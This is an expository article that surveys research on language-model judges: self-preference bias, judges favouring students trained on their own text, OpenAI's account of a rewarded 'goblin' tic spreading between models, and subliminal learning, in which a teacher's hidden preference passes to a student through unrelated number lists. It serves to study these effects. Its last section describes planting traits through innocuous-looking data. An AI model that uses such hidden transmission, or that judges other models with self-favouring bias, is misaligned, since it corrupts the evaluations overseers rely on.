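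A judge's preferences can change even if it never writes anything. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, consider a reward model that developers retrain on the language model's latest answers. The language model learns to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers can reinforce the error. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, new labels made the reward model more accurate when the language model restarted each round. The difference probably depends on whether the new labels expose the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues propose that training account for how the language model's answers will change the next reward model, and report that this prevented the collapse in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

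### A prior and a filter in one chain

Real training has elements of both processes. A new model starts with expectations from its original training, and a judge then influences which text it learns from. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, combined a prior and a filter in the mathematics of iterated learning. They had in mind recommendation systems, which learn from people's reactions to items the systems themselves selected.

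In ordinary iterated learning, the situations a learner meets don't depend on what the previous learner believed. Nasraoui and Shafto let the previous hypothesis h influence them, so that the next input x has probability

(1 − ε) × p_seen(x|h) + ε × q(x)

Here p_seen describes the filtered selection, q an unbiased sample of the world, and ε the share of inputs that are unbiased. The researchers conclude that the chain converges to a mixture of the prior and the bias from filtering. The filter matters more as ε gets smaller. If every input is unbiased, the original theorem applies and the prior alone determines the long-run result.

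ε plays a role similar to that of human text in the summary example, where 30 percent was enough to hold the habit at an intermediate level. But the article's formula doesn't give that level directly, because the filtering term depends on the chain's current state, so the mixture changes as the chain moves. The article is also a preliminary analysis without an experiment, and its filter selects inputs, whereas a judge in preference training selects answers.

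Nasraoui and Shafto also point out an error that such a filter can't correct. If a program shows people only the items it predicts they will like, their reactions can reveal that it was wrong about one of those items, but not that they would have liked an item it left out. Nasraoui and Shafto call the missing items a blind spot, and saturation creates a similar one for a style that has almost disappeared from a model's answers.

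### Ten generations of filtered text

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, by Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu, offers the most detailed experiment on filtering in a chain of language models. The experiment used two open models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The first generation trained on 50,000 passages from a large public text collection. In every later generation, the previous model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The researchers repeated each condition five times.

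Every generation in this experiment restarted from the same base model, so changes could pass down the chain only through the previous generation's text. This is close to the theory of iterated learning, in which all learners have the same prior. Changes accumulated in the text, whereas under the restart rule in the summary example, the original model supplies the candidate answers each time and nothing accumulates.

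The researchers compared three ways of preparing the text:

- With no filter, the next model trained on all the passages.
- With a random filter, it trained on 70 percent of them, picked by chance.
- With a quality filter, it trained on the 70 percent that scored best with a larger model, LLaMA 2 13B. The scores measured whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning.

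The table gives results for LLaMA 2 after ten generations. The middle row measures compositionality, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, as "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank sent a form to the client" do. The last row gives accuracy on a test of interpreting new combinations of familiar words and structures.

| Measure | First text | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
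|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Verbs became more regular throughout. Without a filter, irregular forms in English fell by 43 percent, and the models wrote "swimmed" and "wringed" in otherwise normal sentences. Rare irregular verbs changed first, while "went" mostly survived until the tenth generation. Common exceptions also lasted longest in the simulations of human learners. German and Turkish also became more regular.

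Rare sentence patterns disappeared in a similar order. The rarest quarter of the patterns kept 32 percent of their original variety, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions dropped out after about three generations, and sentences such as "It was Anna who called" after about four. Simple statements with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end. These losses directly affect style because writers use the lost patterns for emphasis and variety.

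Without a filter, compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31. The researchers suggest that learning first makes patterns more systematic and later erases useful distinctions. In support of this, a measure of the variety of meanings stayed almost level for three generations and then fell by about 40 percent. The rise also occurred when the first text came from an artificial grammar with no irregular forms, so it wasn't just the removal of noise. That chain peaked at 0.54 and ended at 0.33, close to where the chain that began with natural text ended.

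Only the quality filter kept compositionality above its starting level. Discarding the same number of passages at random made no significant difference, so the effect depended on which passages the filter removed. The result held with a scoring model from a different family, which makes it less likely that the filter was only favouring text that resembled the scorer's own writing. Mistral showed the same pattern.

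The quality filter slowed the spread of regular verb forms but didn't stop it, probably because a reader can answer questions about a passage just as easily whether it uses "swimmed" or "swam".

Part of the drift may also come from how the models generated text. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words by raising each word's probability to the power of 1.25. Even if every generation copied its text perfectly, this setting alone would turn a 60 to 40 choice between two verb forms into 98 to 2 after ten generations. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the share of regular forms still rose to 0.81, so the setting explains only some of the change.

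Guo and colleagues argue that the unfiltered chains were approaching a resting point, since all five runs ended with similar values and the changes became smaller in later generations. Their figures for verbs don't show much slowing. The regular share rose by about 0.02 per generation both at the start and in the last three generations. The paper also gives two estimates of when the chain would settle, around generation 17 and between generations 25 and 30. Runs that started with the same text and drifted at the same speed would have similar values after ten generations, whether or not they were about to stop.

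## Whether judges favour their own style beyond its merit

The worst case for the summary example assumed that a judge prefers writing like its own. The main evidence for this comes from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, above equally good answers from other sources.

Judges often pick their own answers, but this alone is weak evidence of bias, because those answers may be better. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right every time.

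### Separating preference from quality

To tell preference from quality, researchers compare the judge with an independent standard, such as human ratings, an answer key or a panel of unrelated models. Self-preference is then

(judge's score for its own answer − standard's score for it) − (judge's score for another answer − standard's score for that one)

A judge's self-preference is the amount by which it overrates its own answers minus the amount by which it overrates others' answers. The subtraction allows for judges that are generous to everyone. Suppose the standard gives two answers 7 points each, and the judge gives its own answer 8 and the other 7.5. The judge overrates its own answer by one point and the other by half a point, so its self-preference is half a point.

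When a judge simply picks the better of two answers, generosity cancels out, because a win for one answer is a loss for the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore use win rates. They take the share of comparisons that a model's answers win when the model itself is the judge, and subtract the share they win under the independent standard. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the judge's answer is better by δ and the judge adds a bonus b for its own work, the result is

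1 / (1 + exp(−δ − b)) − 1 / (1 + exp(−δ))

With the bonus of 0.41 from the list example, this comes to 10 percentage points when the answers are equally good, 7 points when δ is 1 and 1.5 points when δ is 3, so the same bias looks much smaller when one answer is much better than the other.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a raw preference can be. Judges from four open model families compared answers from the same four families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study tested whether judges prefer answers from other models in their family. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won. If a judge changed its verdict when the order changed, each side got half a win.

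| Family | Wins under its own family's judge | Average wins of other families under that judge | Wins under the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first column with the last keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. By that measure, each family gains 7.6 points from a judge of its own. In the first two columns, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair, but the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's.

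The average gain across the four families was 6.7 points. Two people who didn't know which model wrote which answer also labelled some of the pairs, and accounting for their verdicts didn't reduce the effect. On average, a family won 55 percent of comparisons under its own judge, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.2, half that of the list example. This figure probably understates the effect, because 55 percent of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers. The gain is still large compared with the gaps on a leaderboard such as AlpacaEval, where adjacent models in the top ten were typically about one point apart.

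### Recognition or familiarity

Two papers from 2024 offered the explanations that later work has tested. In one of them, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), the earlier paper found a correlation between how well models recognise their own news summaries and how much they prefer them.

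Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, connected the preference to familiar text, which they measured by perplexity. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability. If low perplexity explains the judge's preference, the judge doesn't need to recognise its own text, and it would favour text from another source just as much if that text were equally predictable.

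Awuni and colleagues found support for the familiarity explanation. For the judges they tested, answers from the same family had a perplexity of about 2, and answers from other families about 4. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61 percent. They caution that this doesn't show that familiarity causes 61 percent of the effect. Text that is easy to predict may also be better, and they measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

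*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on answers to medical questions, with and without the writers' names. Without names, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing the names made this effect about 8 percent smaller, though it should have grown if judges preferred their own answers mainly because they recognised them. This suggests that judges react to something in the text rather than to knowledge of its author.

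Anthropic often uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models, so it separately tested how naming the model being graded affects the score. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the test, which used records of an AI agent that sometimes did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic told the grader that either Claude or another leading model had produced the record, and asked for a safety score on a ten-point scale. A smaller model that was not one of the graders had actually produced every record.

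Claude Haiku 4.5 scored records measurably better when they had Claude's name on them, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The difference was under 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant. Bias towards the name therefore seems weak in the larger models, but the test left the text unchanged, so it can't measure a preference for Claude's style.

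A judge's preference for familiar text could in principle produce the worst case for summaries. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 times an answer's log-probability to its score. If the log-odds that the judge's own answers end with a summary rise by 1, a summary raises the score by an extra 0.2. The judge's preference for summaries grew by the same rule in the earlier example.

However, Awuni and colleagues measured the average log-probability over all tokens, which a single habit barely affects. In a 400-token answer, raising the log-odds of adding a summary by 1 changes that average by about 0.0025, while the gap between same-family and other text was 0.69. Familiarity is therefore a more plausible reason for a judge to favour a whole way of writing than to favour the habit of closing with a summary.

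### When a judge prefers its own mistakes

Tasks with checkable answers give the clearest independent standard of merit. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual and programming questions. They then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

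Better models chose their own answers more often, and the choice was usually justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86 percent of the time. Both figures can hold because Qwen was rarely wrong when the other answer was right. If it were wrong in 4 out of 100 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and picked its own answer in three or four of those, about 97 percent of its picks for its own answer would still be correct.

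Stronger models were generally more likely than weaker ones to favour their own wrong answers. This could happen without any preference for their own writing, because a model that makes a mistake in a calculation may make the same mistake when it checks an answer, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control to separate self-preference from poor judgment. They took questions on which a judge's answer was inferior to a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with an inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for the other model's answer as often as for its own, the votes reflect poor judgment rather than self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier studies, including both by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Votes for other models' inferior answers accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods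 measured, leaving 10.4 percent.

The rerun of the news summary experiment was especially strong evidence against the recognition explanation. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49 percent chance of winning and other models' inferior summaries a 67 percent chance. A second set and an older GPT model showed the same pattern. The samples were small (59 to 173 summaries), and GPT-5 rather than people judged which summaries were inferior.

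The control also changed which models looked biased. The next table shows the Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval.

| Size of judge | Votes for its own inferior answers | Excess over votes for others' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
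| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge effectively chose at random. Larger judges voted for their own bad answers less often, but when they did choose a bad answer, it was more likely to be their own than someone else's. Only the larger models show a real self-preference here, and those are the models a laboratory would choose as judges.

This helps explain why findings differ on how model size affects bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported that larger models are less biased, with a self-preference of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion parameters. But a judge choosing at random would give the smallest model's answers half the wins, and they deserved far fewer, so much of the 41.7 points probably comes from random judging.

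However, the control may remove too much. If some of the substitute answers came from models related to the judge, or were written in a style the judge also likes, the judge's votes for them would already include a stylistic preference. The remaining 10.4 percent is the extra support a judge gives to its own text over other models' text, and doesn't include any general preference for the way language models write.

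The two groups also disagree about whether reasoning before judging reduces this bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before deciding. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the bias in some judges but increased it in several Qwen models.

### Rewriting the answers

Checkable tasks are of little use for studying style, since an answer's style doesn't affect whether it is correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied open-ended answers instead, using the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. People agreed with this panel on 74 percent of a sample.

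To test the role of style, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both models being compared in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel. When Llama 3.1 8B was compared with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the smaller model's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points after the attractive rewrite. They concluded that a uniform style reduces self-preference.

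Their own figures support a different reading in this case, that self-preference fell because the rewrite made the weaker answers look better to the panel. The smaller model gave its own answers 49.5 percent of the wins before the rewrite and 49.8 percent after it, while the panel's figure for them rose from 30.8 to 42.6 percent. Results for the other judges were mixed. Self-preference fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the humorous rewrite, but rose from 4.1 to 6.4 for the untuned Qwen2.5-72B after the attractive one.

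The researchers' test of training data is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each have a version that its own developer trained to answer questions. The panel found the answers of these two versions almost equally good, with a split of 48 to 52, yet the judges favoured their own by 6.1 and 7.6 points. The researchers then trained the untuned versions of both models on the same 200,000 conversations. The panel's split was now 44 to 56, and the judges favoured their own by only 2.1 and 1.1 points.

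The answers were fairly close in quality in both cases, so differences in quality can't explain much of the gap. Some of the self-preference in the companies' versions probably came from the training each company did after the initial training. The companies' training methods also differed, so the experiment can't show how much was due to the conversations alone.

### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected 20 models' answers to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

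Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from others. A vote for its own answer counted only if the model chose it in both orders. For a baseline, the researchers showed the model pairs of equally good answers by two other authors and picked one answer in each pair as the target. They counted how often the model chose the target in both orders. Self-preference is the rate at which the model chose its own answers minus this baseline rate.

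Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74 percent of the time and the targets 43 percent, a self-preference of 31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's self-preference was 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19 percent of the time and the targets 42 percent, a self-preference of minus 23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

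One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, chose its own answers and the targets at the same rate of 0.7 percent. A fair and consistent judge would choose an arbitrary target about half the time. The low rate means this model was mostly following the order of the answers, so its near-zero score isn't evidence that it is fair.

The negative scores are hard to reconcile with a general rule that judges favour their own style. They also count against the view that judges simply favour familiar text, since a model's own answers should be about as familiar to it as any text can be. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its successor this way, it would tend to push the new model away from Sonnet 4.5's habits.

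These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini, the two models that decided which answers were equal. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.66, although human groupings of difficult cases matched the equal or unequal labels 80 percent of the time. If both models score some feature of Claude's answers higher than Claude does, Claude will seem to undervalue its own answers, and its negative score will reflect a disagreement about what makes an answer good.

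Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it removes such a taste only if the judge's own answers are typical in that respect. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer every time and an arbitrary target half the time. Its self-preference would be 50 percentage points, even though it would treat anyone else's long answer the same way.

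This is a flaw when measuring self-preference, but it matters less for a chain of models. A judge that writes long answers and rewards long answers will promote length whether or not it favours answers because they are its own.

### Distinct styles and shared tastes

Models have distinct styles that a judge could prefer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written an answer. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. ChatGPT's answers stood out for words such as "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's for openings such as "based on the text". For four open model families, accuracy was 87.3 percent before post-training and 96.3 percent after it, so post-training seems to make the styles more distinct.

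But two models can be easy to tell apart and still share a stylistic habit. Both may use bulleted lists, for example, with one introducing them with "certainly" and the other with "here's a summary". A judge that favours lists will reward both, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how often this happens.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured two such preferences separately. In one set of answer pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. In another set of 50 pairs, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but added only filler. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer.

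| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The preference for length differed by model family. The Gemini and Llama judges rewarded filler, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude leaned toward the shorter version, though with 50 pairs its score of −0.12 could easily be chance. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88 percent of the time, so none of them simply preferred shorter answers.

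By contrast, every judge favoured markdown, four of them strongly. Human readers might also prefer it, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. To check, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap is wide.

The shared taste for markdown may be much stronger than judges' preference for models from their own family. If ties count as half, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.68 means that markdown won 84 percent of the comparisons, which corresponds to a reward bonus of about 1.7. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the bonus from a same-family judge was about 0.2. The two studies used different judges and prompts, so this comparison is only rough.

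The difference matters when developers choose a judge. If the problem is a Llama judge's bias toward filler, a judge from another family can help. But replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro would leave the markdown problem about as large as before. GPT-4o would have been a better choice in this test because its measured bias was neutral, not because it comes from another company.

Averaging over several judges also doesn't remove the tastes they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. It also reports that the judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, while human ratings of the same material did not. Length, markdown and signs of enthusiasm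 didn't explain this agreement.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges given detailed grading criteria still favoured their own answers and those of models in the same family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that removing the criteria didn't weaken self-preference in its medical test, and concludes that rewriting criteria is unlikely to be an effective way to control it.

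The same question arises when companies test their own models before release. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluators in the system card come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Evaluators from other companies would help reveal assumptions peculiar to Claude models, but would be less likely to reveal preferences that models from different companies share, such as the preference for markdown that Claude, Gemini and Llama judges all showed.

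For that kind of bias, developers need human comparisons or a change to the answers. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before a model judges them. Asking the judge to reason step by step first also helped, but only lowered Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

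## Whether one generation's preferences reach the next

A judge's preference for markdown or closing summaries can compound across generations only if the next model both writes more in that style and favours it when grading. There is good evidence that writing style passes from one model to another, but much less evidence that the preference for it does.

### Judges that favour their students

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favours a model trained on the judge's writing, an effect they call preference leakage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They chose versions without post-training so that these student models wouldn't already have learned another chatbot's style. The three larger models then judged the students'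 answers to 1,305 test prompts, comparing two students at a time.

Take a student of judge A and a student of judge B. Let a be the share of comparisons that A's student wins when A judges, and b the share that the same student wins when B judges. If a tie counts as half a win, the leakage score works out to

½ × [(a − b)/(a + b) + (a − b)/(2 − a − b)]

The score is positive when each judge rates its own student more favorably than the other judge does. If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a and b add up to 1 and the score is a − b.

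With the Mistral students, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6 percent. A pair would get about this score if one teacher's student won 62 percent of comparisons when judged by its own teacher and 38 percent when judged by the other. The matching reward bonus is about 0.48, slightly more than the 0.41 in the list example. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4 percent, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1 percent. The Qwen students showed a similar pattern, with scores of 27.9, 21.9 and 1.7 percent in the same order.

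Leakage was large only in the pairs that included Gemini. The score depends on the gap between two judges' verdicts, so it can't show whether both judges are biased or only one. Gemini may have caused most of the effect, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences and favour each other's students, which the score wouldn't detect.

Li and colleagues then tested more distant relationships between judge and student, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The last column converts each score into the share of wins a judge would give its related student if the students were equally good and the judges equally biased.

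| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score | Wins for the related student |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% | 62% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% | 54% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% | 51% |

In the second and third rows, which are closest to a chain of generations, a Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers and then generated the training data for a new Mistral student. The features the judge preferred had to be copied twice to reach that student, yet the score hardly fell. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker. A judge that chooses more randomly produces a smaller gap, so 2.8 percent may understate how much these models' preferences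 overlap.

### What strengthens or weakens the leak

The training method strongly affected the score. In one variant, Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written conversations. They then sampled two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one, and trained the student on the choices with DPO. The score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for students that imitated the judge's text, which fits the earlier argument that labels carry less style than text does. But 5.2 percent still corresponds to a bonus of about 0.10. The experiment had only one round of labelling, and further rounds could increase the bonus.

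Leakage rose roughly in proportion to the share of training data generated by the judge, and there was no level below which it disappeared. The smallest student models had the highest leakage scores, perhaps because a small model can copy a format more easily than it can learn to reason. Math questions produced the least leakage, and subjective tasks such as writing produced more.

To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 when the style was neutralised, 9.8 when the format was neutralised, and 11.2 when the wording was changed. Some of the reduction might come from having one model rewrite everything, which makes answers more alike. In a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce GPT-4's bias toward its students. Correcting the judge's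 scores with held-out examples cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

The judges favoured their own students' answers, apparently without being able to identify them. When asked which answers their own students had written, they did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three teachers' students apart 82 percent of the time, so the students had clearly inherited recognisable features. Judges can reward such features without identifying where they came from.

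However, none of these students acted as judges, so the experiment shows that a student can inherit a style its teacher prefers, but not whether it also inherits the preference.

### How the goblins spread

The fullest public account of a habit passing between released models is OpenAI's April 2026 report on its models' use of the word "goblin". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

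A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the mentions were concentrated. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instructions for Nerdy asked for "playful use of language", which explains some of the difference. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. That figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

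OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions, though from a much lower starting level.

OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
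3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as fine-tuning data.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to use the word.

The audit and the rising word counts support the first three steps. For the fourth, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI's account does not include a direct test of the fifth step, which would require training a second model without those examples.

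OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had already removed the reward and begun filtering creature words from training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent. Reused text probably helped the habit persist after the personality was retired. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the same reward, and the account doesn't show how much each contributed.

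OpenAI also doesn't identify what computed the reward. It could have been an earlier language model, a reward model trained on human labels, or something else. Even if an earlier model gave the scores, it may have favoured goblins because its instructions described a playful style, not because its own writing used the word. The case shows a preference being inherited through a reward and reused text, but it isn't evidence of self-preference.

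### When a trained habit spreads

Developers often find that training changes a model's behaviour too little. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If style worked the same way, a habit rewarded in one kind of answer would mostly stay in that kind of answer, and less of it would pass to the next generation.

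The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mentions of goblins spread in relative terms, but two-thirds of them still appeared in one-fortieth of the responses. OpenAI could detect the rest because counting a rare word across ChatGPT's traffic is very sensitive, probably more so than most tests of character. Selection also plays a part, since a tic confined to one part of a product rarely gets a public investigation.

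The kind of training matters too. Anthropic found that training Claude on cases close to a test of misbehaviour improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well had wider effects, despite looking nothing like the tests. Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles for each, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

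A word like "goblin" fits into almost any answer, but to behave well a model must work out what each new situation calls for. Verbal habits may therefore spread more easily than character traits, though none of these experiments compared the two. If so, when a laboratory uses a narrow reward, verbal habits are more likely than good traits to spread beyond where the reward was applied.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

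A student model can inherit its teacher's preference from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

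The original explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the student has these weights and the teacher differs from them by a small change Δ, which includes its love of owls. To a first approximation, their outputs on any input differ by JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by Δ shows whether it points toward the teacher:

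Δᵀ × ηJᵀJΔ = η × |JΔ|²

The result is never negative, so learning to imitate the teacher on any material, including numbers, tends to pull the student toward the teacher in other respects. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because Δ then no longer describes a small change to the student. It is also only a rough guide to experiments where the teacher's preference comes from an instruction rather than a change to its weights.

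*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no convincing transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. For example, a Qwen student whose OLMo teacher preferred dogs named dogs 5.2 percent of the time, down from 10.1 percent before training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects with many more runs. They used small open models whose developers had released versions with different starting weights or training data. The table gives the share of students that had a stronger animal preference after training than every comparison student, and the typical increase among those that did.

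| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Typical increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

Preferences can pass from one model to another without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually much weaker. A company that builds each generation on the same base model therefore has more reason to worry about hidden inheritance than one that starts from scratch each time.

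The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Many researchers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues report that after training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA itself causes the effect. Feng and colleagues dispute this because students whose weights are all trained also acquire the preference if they get far more data.

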